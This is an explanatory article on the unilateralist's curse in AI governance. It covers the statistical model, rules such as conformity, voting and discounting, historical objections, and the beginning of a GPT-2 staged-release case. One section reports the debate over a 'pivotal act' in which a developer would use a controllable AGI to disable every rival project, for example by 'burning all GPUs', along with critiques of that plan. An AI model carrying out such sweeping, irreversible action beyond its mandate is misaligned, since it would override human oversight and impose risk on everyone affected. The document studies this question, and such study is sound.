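# What counts as unilateralist action in AI strategy and governance

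## The meaning of unilateralist action and the statistical argument against it

In AI strategy and governance, people call an action "unilateralist" when one person or organisation takes a step with wide consequences on its own judgment, without the agreement of others who have a stake in it. Examples might include a laboratory publishing a model that its competitors would have kept back, or a campaigner approaching a minister before most of the field thinks the time is right. The statistical argument against unilateralist action is that well-meaning people who are each free to act alone will, between them, take too many harmful steps.

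The argument predates its use in AI, and one of its plainest examples comes from farming. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, partly for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

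Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin to illustrate a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil something regardless of what the other members want. Austin, like any other landowner who could pay for the shipping, needed nobody's permission. The definition depends on what the members are able to do, not on their motives or manner, and it doesn't require that anyone object at the time.

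### Unilateral, unilateralist, and a term of abuse

"Unilateral" means only that someone acted alone, as when a company rewrites its own holiday policy or an inventor publishes something that nobody else has discovered. "Unilateralist", as this literature uses it, also implies that peers could have done the same and held back. The peers matter because their restraint is evidence. If ten competent people have considered a step and not taken it, the eleventh has some reason to think they may have seen a problem with it.

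In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish nuclear physicist, noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process. He realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments, and some of them may well have kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong. Rotblat had acted for the common good, but he later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

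It can be hard to say who belongs to the group. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. Anyone who had judged the risk of disclosure by counting the four governments would have left out the magazine's staff.

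In the structural sense used so far, an act is unilateralist because of the situation in which somebody performs it. People also use the word in a procedural sense, for an act that skips consultation or bypasses a recognised channel such as a board, a regulator or a legislature. Acts are often unilateralist in one sense but not the other. Suppose five companies each hold a model that could help an amateur make a virus, and four of them keep theirs locked up. The fifth takes advice, wins a board vote and releases its model. The release is unilateralist in the structural sense, even though the company skipped no procedure. An employee who writes to a member of parliament behind her manager's back acts unilaterally only in the procedural sense. She has bypassed a channel, but she cannot settle the matter herself because parliament still has to decide what to do.

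In disputes over lobbying and publicity, people often use "unilateralist" simply as a reproach, meaning something like "reckless" or "presumptuous". Someone called this can fairly ask whether he is accused of skipping a procedure or of settling something his peers had deliberately left alone. The statistical argument supports only the second charge.

### The model

Suppose N actors are each considering the same step. The step has a true value, V*, which is positive if the step would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, so each actor forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors average zero and are independent, so knowing one actor's error wouldn't help predict another's. Every actor wants only to do good, and therefore goes ahead only if its own estimate is above zero.

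Take a harmful step, with V* below zero. An actor mistakes it for a good one only if his error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d must exceed −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then rightly holds back with probability F(−V*), and wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The harm occurs unless every one of them holds back, so the probability that someone acts wrongly is

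1 − F(−V*)^N

For a worked case, let V* = −1 and let the errors follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The step is then harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the error. F(1) is 0.841, so one actor alone gets it wrong 15.9% of the time. Two actors give 1 − 0.841², or 29.2%. Four give 49.9%, and five give 57.8%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the figure passes 50% at four actors. Strictly it falls a hair short there and passes with the fifth, which makes no difference to the argument.) The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful step for milder and more serious harms:

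| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

This tendency is the unilateralist's curse. Individuals are equally careful all the way down a column, but with more actors there are more chances for someone to overestimate the value of the step. With enough actors a mistake becomes almost certain, because the chance that any one actor refrains, F(−V*), is less than one, and the chance that they all refrain shrinks towards zero as actors are added. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in a note to *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working-paper version. The one exception is when errors have an upper limit and the step is worse than that limit, so no actor can overestimate its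 value by enough to take it.

The expected loss from the unilateralist's curse is largest for moderately harmful steps. With five actors, a step at V* = −2 has an expected loss of 2 × 0.109, or about 0.22. The expected loss peaks at about 0.58 close to V* = −1 and is 0.42 at V* = −0.5. Nearly everyone recognises a very harmful step as harmful, and a trivially harmful one does little damage if somebody takes it. The largest losses come when the harm is real but about the size of an ordinary error of judgment, which is also where sensible people disagree about whether to act.

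Freedom to act alone helps when a step would do good. If V* = +1, the step is blocked only if all five actors underestimate its value enough to reject it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. A single decision-maker would miss the same opportunity 15.9% of the time. Letting anyone act therefore nearly eliminates missed opportunities but makes harmful steps much more common. Whether this is worse overall depends on how many of the available steps are good. If every step is worth either +1 or −1, the formula above implies that five free actors do better than a single decision-maker only when more than about 73% of the steps are good. The curse could therefore be worth accepting in a field where most new ideas are sound. The argument against acting alone is strong where a large share of the tempting steps are mistakes, but it provides no way to find out whether AI is such a field.

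### The winner's curse

Economists know the same effect from auctions. When several bidders estimate what an object is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. With standard normal errors, the top estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value for five bidders and 1.54 above it for ten. If five actors judge a harmful step at V* = −1 with the same errors, the most hopeful of them will on average value it at +0.16, as if it were mildly good. The bidder wants a bargain for himself and the actor in the model wants to benefit everyone, but in both cases the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts.

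Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups whose members are right more often than not and err independently. As such a group grows, its average judgment becomes more accurate, but its highest judgment becomes less accurate. A majority vote depends on the middle of the group, whereas the outcome in a unilateralist situation depends on its most optimistic member. If the five actors facing a step at V* = −1 voted on it, with no discussion or new information, they would make the wrong choice 3.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in such a situation should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse.

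### When one refusal is enough

The reverse of the curse occurs whenever a single member can block what the others want. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world, alive or dead, weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr is not released. A treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it has the same structure, as does a committee that can act only when every member attends.

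The same arithmetic applies, with the sign reversed, when any one actor can block a good step, which is called spoiling. Suppose the step's true value is V* = +1 and each of five actors has a veto. Each actor vetoes the step if their estimate of its value falls below zero, which happens 15.9% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five vetoes it is again 57.8%. The good step is therefore blocked more often than not, even though every actor wants the best for all and judges correctly 84% of the time.

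This makes the obvious remedy for the curse, requiring everyone's consent, look less attractive. Such a rule would almost eliminate harmful steps of the size considered here, since all five actors would have to overestimate a step's value at once, but it would block more than half of the good ones. Refusing is therefore not automatically the safe choice. In the structural sense, a person whose own low estimate leads him to block an agreement that all the others want is as much a unilateralist as one who goes ahead against their wishes.

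### Good intentions and shared mistakes

The model doesn't require anyone to be selfish, since all the actors share the same aim and differ only in how they read the facts. Self-interest can make matters worse. According to the 2013 working paper, a self-interested actor may go wrong from the public's point of view either because what is good for him is bad for everyone else, or because he overestimates what the step will do even for him. Both happen, and both are problems in addition to the curse. A developer accused of unilateralism who replies that he meant well may therefore have answered an implied accusation of bad motives, but he has not answered the structural charge.

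The curse does not require bias either. The errors in the model are symmetric, so the actors' estimates are correct on average. A general bias moves everybody's estimate up or down, which is equivalent to reading a different column of the table. If enthusiasm adds 0.5 to every estimate of a step whose true value is −1, the actors behave as though it were worth −0.5, and the chance that at least one of five goes ahead rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. If caution subtracts 1, they behave as though it were worth −2, and the chance drops to 10.9%. Such caution slows the growth of the risk but doesn't stop it, and with twenty actors the chance is 36.9%. Bostrom and colleagues allow that the curse could sometimes do good by offsetting a pessimistic bias, though they suspect that such cases are rare.

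Independence is the assumption that real groups are most likely to violate. People who work on AI risk read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the group would behave like one person, and the chance of a wrongful step at V* = −1 would stay at 15.9% however many members it had. Partial correlation puts the risk between this figure and the risk under independence. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, five actors produce a wrongful step about 41% of the time, and the risk still climbs towards certainty as the group grows. A close-knit community is therefore still subject to the curse unless its members think almost exactly alike.

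Correlated errors also make consulting peers less useful. If an actor and his peers have all relied on the same flawed analysis, he learns little from their agreement with him and not much more from their disagreement with an outsider. The same correlation also makes the group less subject to the unilateralist's curse.

### When the curse applies

The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, written for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that may have morally significant mental states, breaks the curse down into six conditions, which need only hold "near enough":

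- Several actors have shared goals.
- More than one of them can take the step alone, whatever the others do.
- The step makes a significant difference to those goals.
- The actors judge its value independently and fallibly, so that their judgments vary and none of them knows for sure whether the value is positive.
- Each acts if and only if his own judgment favours the step.
- The step becomes more likely as the number of actors grows, though its value does not change, and so it happens more often than it should.

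The last item follows when the other five hold. Those five are useful mainly for spotting cases that merely resemble the curse. Two companies competing for customers do not share a goal in the relevant sense, and if one releases a product too early, greed or competition will usually explain it without the statistical argument. Actors who already settle such questions by a vote do not meet the condition of deciding on one's own judgment. If everyone can measure the effects of a step accurately, errors are small compared with the stakes, and the far right of the table applies, where the risk stays low until the group is quite large.

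The condition that an actor be able to act alone is hard to apply to political advocacy. An actor who urges a government to regulate AI cannot bring about the regulation alone, because the government decides and also hears from others. But one actor can draw a government's attention to a subject, and nobody can easily undo that. Whether the curse applies to a lobbyist depends on whether one treats the law or the attention as the initiative, and people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about that.

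In the original model, Bostrom and colleagues also explicitly assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption is a good fit for publishing a secret but a rather poor one for building a powerful AI system, because a careful builder and a careless one would produce different results.

Irreversibility makes the curse worse but is not a condition for it. A milder form remains when people can undo the step. They waste effort undoing it, the damage may come before anyone notices the problem, and actors who disagree may repeatedly take and reverse the same step.

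### States that go their own way

In international politics, "unilateral" usually describes a state that acts outside multilateral bodies such as the United Nations. This is the procedural sense applied to countries, but the structure can be present among them too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the Earth's average temperature falls by almost a degree.

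The comment on national law applies directly to AI. If every developer obeys the law of its own country and no international law covers the matter, the decision moves from companies to governments, and the government most optimistic about the technology is the one most likely to permit it. National regulation may cut the number of independent actors from dozens to a handful, but it still leaves more than one. That reduction helps. On the figures above, going from ten actors to five lowers the chance that at least one proceeds from 82.2% to 57.8%.

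Multilateral bodies have their own weakness, which is blocking. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any resolution that is not purely procedural. Some vetoes serve the national interest, and the model does not apply to them. Others may rest on a sincere estimate of the common good, or at least their defenders present them that way. The United States, for example, justified its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by saying that the text would impede peace talks. To the extent that such claims are honest, the most pessimistic of the five members' estimates determines whether a resolution is vetoed.

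### The pivotal act

Writers on AI risk also discuss a "unilateral pivotal act". A pivotal act is a single large action that puts humanity on a safer path. In the version that caused the dispute, the first developer to build a controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would use it to stop every other AGI project in the world. The best-known illustration comes from the essay *AGI Ruin* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote of using an AI to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train their models. He argued that no gentler act would be enough, because preventing all other AGIs from coming into existence takes a great deal of power, and that an AI with that much power could not be safe merely by being weak.

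Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, attacked the idea from within the same circle. He reconstructed the reasoning from two premises. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted both premises, except that he said the world, not the group, would be letting the others continue, but he denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that well before a company reaches AGI, it will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not previously believe in the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company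 never has to rely on force alone to stop the other projects.

Much of Critch's case concerned the harm the plan would do before anyone carried it out. Staff move between companies, and intentions leak. Rivals who learn that a laboratory means to wreck their equipment will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder and take more risks. The laboratory itself would have to recruit people comfortable with being hostile towards the rest of the world, and might find them hard to manage. He thought humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware that runs an out-of-control AI, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. In a second post two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that several states and companies could each put part of such a system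 in place. He called this a pivotal process and admitted that it would involve "solving a ton of coordination problems".

Both of Critch's posts drew objections. Adam Scherlis replied to the first that people who favour pivotal acts picture a world much like the present one, in which they are worried and most institutions are not. Telling them to leave the matter to the UN is no use if they can't make the UN care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," he wrote. Under the second post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and that a vaguer proposal only sounds less frightening. Another commenter on that post distinguished two meanings of "safer": less likely to cause a bad outcome, and less likely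 to be followed by one. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts becomes safer in the first sense, but it has not made anyone safer in the second if somebody else then builds a lethal AGI.

The unilateralist's curse counts fairly heavily against attempting a pivotal act. If several developers come within reach of AGI, the one that attempts the act will tend to be the one most confident that its own system is under control, and overconfidence about this could have fatal and permanent consequences. But defenders of the act can appeal to the curse too. If a single unsafe AGI is enough for catastrophe, then building AGI is already a unilateralist situation, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. On that view, restraint by careful laboratories achieves little by itself, and somebody has to stop the most optimistic developer from making that decision. Critch could grant all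 of this, because his argument depends on whether governments and other outsiders can do so. Scherlis called pessimism about persuading institutions the biggest crux.

Later events have changed some of the pessimists' views. MIRI (2024) reported that discussion of extinction risk had grown and improved, including among policymakers, and that governments now seemed more likely to enact meaningful regulation. It had therefore made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its main objectives in 2023. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still held that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, built a superhuman AI with present methods, and it pointed to widespread calls for an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. Such a treaty would be vulnerable to both forms of the curse, since one important state could hold it up by refusing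 to sign, and one developer outside its reach could defeat it by building a superintelligence.

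## Rules for judging an actor who goes alone, and objections to them

Under the principle of conformity, people may still act or block alone, but should do so less often, by enough to lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues say a policy "lifts" the curse if we would expect neither too many initiatives nor too few when everyone follows it. The principle sets a target for the whole group but leaves open how each member should help to reach it. The 2016 article describes three routes: sharing information, discounting one's own estimate, and deferring to a procedure while privately disagreeing with its verdict.

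### Sharing information

Actors can pool their data and reasoning to try to resolve their disagreement. If five actors with standard normal errors average their estimates, the average has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1, and the chance of approving a harmful step at V* = −1 drops to 1.3%.

But discussion takes time, and actors may not know who else is in their position. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to disclose something at all. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, for example, they couldn't ask their whole profession whether to publish it without disclosing it. And people often still disagree after they have all heard the same facts.

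Criticism from peers can help even without full agreement. In a hypothetical example from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, ten organisations each judge a tricky proposal correctly 90% of the time. If the proposal is harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will pursue it. If internal scrutiny lowers each organisation's error rate from 10% to 7%, and scrutiny by outsiders lowers it further to 3%, that chance falls to 26%.

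### Discounting one's own estimate

An actor who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse. Sensible bidders at an auction "shade" their bids by offering what the object would probably be worth if they won, which is less than their raw estimate. An actor in a unilateralist situation can likewise ask what the step would be worth if his own decision determined whether it was taken. His decision determines this only if everyone else has declined, and their refusal is evidence that he is too optimistic.

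Bostrom and colleagues calculate the right discount for a case in which the true value of a step and the noise in each estimate both follow the standard normal distribution. Good and bad steps are then equally common. Suppose that every actor goes ahead only if its estimate is above some threshold T. The best threshold for N actors is the one that maximises

∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here P(V) is the probability density of the value V before anyone has made an estimate, and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the N estimates exceeds T. A single actor should use a threshold of 0, which means trusting its own estimate. For two actors the best threshold is 0.54, and for four it is 1, so each of the four should act only if its estimate of the step's value exceeds one standard deviation of the noise.

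With four actors, this rule cuts the chance of a harmful step at V* = −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%, but it raises the chance that nobody takes a good step at V* = +1 from less than 0.1% to about 6%. The benefit depends on everyone using the rule. If only one of the four uses the threshold and the others trust their raw estimates, the chance of the harmful step is still 41.8%. The actors also need to know roughly how many others there are. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can reason this way in practice, partly because real values can seldom be expressed as comparable numbers.

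*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the same problem, is more hopeful about the theory. In its simpler model, a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor gets a hint that is usually right. If everyone else acts on a favourable hint, it can't be rational for you to do so, because your choice matters only when all their hints were unfavourable. But if everyone reasons this way and does nothing, you learn nothing from their inaction and might as well trust your hint. The essay's solution is for each actor with a favourable hint to act only some of the time, about 15% for fifteen actors whose hints are right 75% of the time. On its formulas, a harmful step then happens 43% of the time, compared with 98.7% if everyone always follows their hints. A majority vote would get it wrong 1.7% of the time. The essay acknowledges that rational unilateralists are "still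 rather lousy".

People often don't discount their estimates enough without being told to. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. The participants shared a goal but had different information about whether a risky event would further it, and any of them could make it happen. They usually made it happen too often, because they acted when their own information only slightly favoured it, even if others might know more. A dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Those conditions fit frontier developers better than the much larger number of people who can publish an idea or write to a politician, so the curse may be weaker among developers than the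 arithmetic alone implies.

### Deferring in action

Under the remaining approach, "comply in action, defy in thought", an actor keeps his opinion but lets somebody or something else decide. In principle almost any arrangement would work. For example, if only the tallest person able to take the step could decide, the chance of a harmful step at V* = −1 would be 15.9%, the same as for any single actor. But nobody would accept this rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment, so Bostrom and colleagues propose three other rules.

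One rule is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. Their procedure had no legal force but may have worked. However, an existing procedure may itself be biased, a weakness of the rule that the 2016 article acknowledges but the 2013 working paper doesn't.

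Where no suitable institution exists, actors can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The microbiologists decided by consensus, but a group could also take a majority vote and abide by the result. If actors can't communicate, each can imagine the vote and act only if they think the majority would be in favour. An imagined vote is less reliable than a real one because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains actors who know they are more optimistic than most.

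A real vote lowers the risk of wrongly taking the step. With five actors and V* = −1, each wrongly favours the step with probability 0.159, and the vote wrongly approves it only if at least three of them do. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.159³ × 0.841², or 2.8%, and the chances of four and five bring the total to 3.1%. The table compares this with other rules for the same five actors.

| Rule | Harmful step taken (V* = −1) | Good step missed (V* = +1) |
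|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may act, but only on an estimate above 1.13 | about 8% | about 5% |
| One designated person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Voting does not remove an error that everybody shares. If general enthusiasm adds 0.5 to all five estimates, the majority approves the harmful step 17.5% of the time.

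### The record of useful dissenters

The principle can look bad when applied to the past. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call "embarrassing for our argumentation". They add in a note that Galileo may not have been in a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear how many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

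They have three replies. Perhaps people remember the dissenters who were right and forget the ones who did harm. Perhaps the curse was useful because it offset an even stronger tendency to defer to authority. Or perhaps humanity was lucky. A long run of luck is less implausible if the outcomes were correlated, because all those scientists and inventors were then in effect making one large bet on the benefits of science, which could pay off even if it was unwise. The 2016 article drops Galileo's name and the reply about luck, but keeps the other two replies and the admission that universal conformity might not have made history go better.

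Which reply is right affects what people should do now. If past dissenters were just lucky, people should start conforming today, but if they were correcting for too much deference, conforming is a good idea only where that excess has gone. The 2013 paper warns that removing one of two opposing biases can make things worse overall. It also suggests that scientists have probably become much less deferential since the Enlightenment, now that prizes go to originality. That may be true of AI researchers, but it is less obviously true of employees who would lose their jobs by speaking up.

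Hornbein (2020) argues in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good* that the pressure to conform is still strong nearly everywhere. People copy those around them, stay loyal to friends and factions, and punish dissenters with anything from lost funding to execution. Better ways of doing things are already hard to find, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Hornbein lists people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983.

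Some of these examples don't fit the curse. Schindler and Tubman defied people whose aims they rejected, whereas the curse concerns people who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. One reader made this point in a comment on the essay about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Semmelweis's colleagues did share his aim, but a hospital can stop requiring handwashing if it proves to be a mistake. Petrov is a better example for Hornbein. His fellow officers presumably also wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and an imagined vote among them might well have favoured passing on the alarm.

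Hornbein also argues that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, and well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of it. Hornbein concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm rather than a "vague heuristic". Asking for a specific harm seems right. The curse is a reason to distrust a lone optimist's estimate, but it can't show that a particular step is harmful, so invoking it isn't enough to end an argument. The claim that people already understand the danger fits AI poorly, because well-informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and the curse depends on such disagreement.

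Other readers replied that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies increasingly have irreversible global effects. Someone answered that people in every age could have made the same claim. A third reader drew a useful distinction: if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could determine whether humanity survives.

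### Where institutions already cope

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it makes a practical difference. He thought society often manages the curse even when nobody involved has heard of it. In his examples, a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even if rival researchers might withhold it, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. An entrepreneur whose idea everyone else has rejected will probably fail, but the public gains from having many people try. Long negotiations over pollution force countries to share their estimates, although diplomats designed the process to solve a different problem.

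Armstrong named three kinds of case in which this protection is weak. The first is a small chance of an extreme disaster, which society has had little practice handling. For example, researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work by citing internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, which are tools for ordinary research. The second is a poorly regulated field, such as petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no good way to catch the harm done by adding lead. The third is new technology, especially from a company large enough to reach so many people at once that regulators can't easily withdraw the product. He placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

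This is a limit on the principle more than an objection to it, and it answers much of Hornbein's complaint. Conformity matters most where nobody can catch a mistake later. The case for restraint should therefore weaken as institutions improve, because a developer's overconfidence is less dangerous if a competent regulator can block or recall its model.

### Groups that are already powerful

In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection that they later dropped. The principle helps groups to act together, and some groups are already too powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by pulling out. Society is better off if each boss leaves when it suits him. Even if the principle is meant only for people who act for the common good, mafia bosses may sincerely believe that they do, and a boss who tried to follow the principle would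 then help to hold the cartel together.

The same worry applies to respectable groups. If the leading AI companies agreed that none would take a disputed step without the support of most of the others, they would release fewer dangerous models, but they would also find it easier to keep embarrassing findings quiet. The working paper's reply is that much depends on how one defines the group. If the imagined voters include the public as well as the insiders, the cartel loses the vote, and a whistleblower such as Daniel Ellsberg may win it. The 2016 article keeps Ellsberg as part of the historical record but omits the mafia and the general point about power.

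### Who belongs in the vote

Both versions discuss this dispute without settling it. If only the people able to take the step can vote, it is usually possible to identify the voters. But suppose that three actors could take a step, two of them favour it, and almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. A vote of two to one hardly seems enough. In 2016 Bostrom and colleagues added an argument based on knowledge to this one based on fairness, suggesting that perhaps everyone competent to judge the step should have a vote, whether or not they could take it themselves.

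Limiting a vote to those able to act can also skew the result. Some people lack the means to take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. If only organisations capable of training frontier models could vote on building superintelligence, the vote would leave out everyone who considered founding such an organisation and chose not to. The remaining voters would have been selected for optimism, so even their median view could be badly wrong.

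Including outsiders is also difficult because they may lack the information needed to decide. For imagined votes, a note in the 2013 paper suggests that experts with a dangerous secret could ask how members of the public would vote if they knew the secret and had to decide whether to release it in a world where it was still secret. Experts can easily attribute their own views to the public when they imagine such a vote.

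There is also a case for excluding some of those who can act. If five countries can cool the planet and one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let that country influence the other four. Excluding it might also encourage countries to accept the result.

Counting how many people hold a view can mislead for another reason. One reader of Hornbein's essay pointed out that if 90% of a population takes its view from a single guru, that opinion looks like the view of an overwhelming majority, although it reflects only one person's thinking. The remaining 10% may have reached the opposite view independently of one another, which would make their agreement better evidence. The reader advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

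### When it matters who acts

All these rules assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops that assumption in a model of two competitors racing to build AGI. A catastrophe would ruin both, and each believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more willing each is to move first, because waiting lets a rival it considers more careless build AGI first. In this model, the developers most afraid of AGI therefore have the strongest incentive to race.

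The paper presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but it works differently from the original model, in which an actor who becomes more worried about a step is less likely to take it. Discounting can still help if the developer applies it to the belief that it is safer than its competitor. Two competitors can't each be safer than the other, so a developer who moves first because of this belief should ask how often developers in its position are wrong.

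### Six questions

This literature suggests six questions to ask about anyone who goes alone.

1. Could the actor settle the outcome alone? This comes from the definition of a unilateralist situation in the 2016 article, and if the answer is no, the statistical argument loses most of its force. There are cases in between. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a situation in which any two advocates could start a political movement that most of the others think premature. With five actors and V* = −1, the chance of a harmful step is 57.8% if one person is enough, 18.1% if it takes two and 3.1% if it takes three.

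2. Were others able to act but holding back? The best threshold for action rises with the number of such people. In *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, Aaron Scher advises anyone in this position to find out why the others haven't acted. They may have judged the step harmful, but they may also never have thought of it, or may think somebody else is better placed to take it. Appearances can mislead in the other direction too. A donor who wants to pay leading mathematicians to work on AI safety may believe that nobody has tried, when others have tried and kept quiet to protect their reputations.

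3. Did the actor consult them, and could their objections have changed the decision? Sharing information and voting both depend on this. The flu researchers in Armstrong's example did consult people, but they chose reviewers who were likely to agree with them. Telling peers about a decision already taken is a courtesy, and it does nothing to lift the curse.

4. Did the actor have authority, or break a rule? The source is the advice to defer to existing institutions. A note in the 2013 paper links it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act more in line with his own reasons by obeying than by judging for himself. By that standard, breaking a rule counts for less when the body that made it is biased or ignorant of the subject.

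5. Can anyone undo the act? The curse is milder if they can. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), written for the effective altruism movement, recommends avoiding or delaying such decisions when uncertainty is high, and gives the example of making the movement's brand explicitly political. Delay has a cost of its own if the chance to act will not return.

6. Did those affected have a say? This takes up the dispute over who belongs in the vote. Often nobody can ask them, because they are too many or because asking would reveal the secret. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders proposes a standard that an AI developer could apply even then: it should not impose significant risks on other people without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.

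## Releasing a model its developer withheld: GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish it in full. Several other groups could build a copy, any of them could put it online, and by the end of August one had done so. Few events in AI match the model of the unilateralist's curse so closely.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in a similar style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, it produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it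 sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

The researchers feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. They withheld the training data, the training code and the model's weights, the learned parameter values that would let anyone with suitable hardware run it. Instead, they published a paper and a much smaller version of the model. They called this an experiment and said they were not sure it was the right decision. They acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the full model, but they thought withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

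In May OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions in stages, and it began sharing the biggest ones privately with selected research partners.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(Accounts from the time often give the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million. OpenAI later corrected them.)

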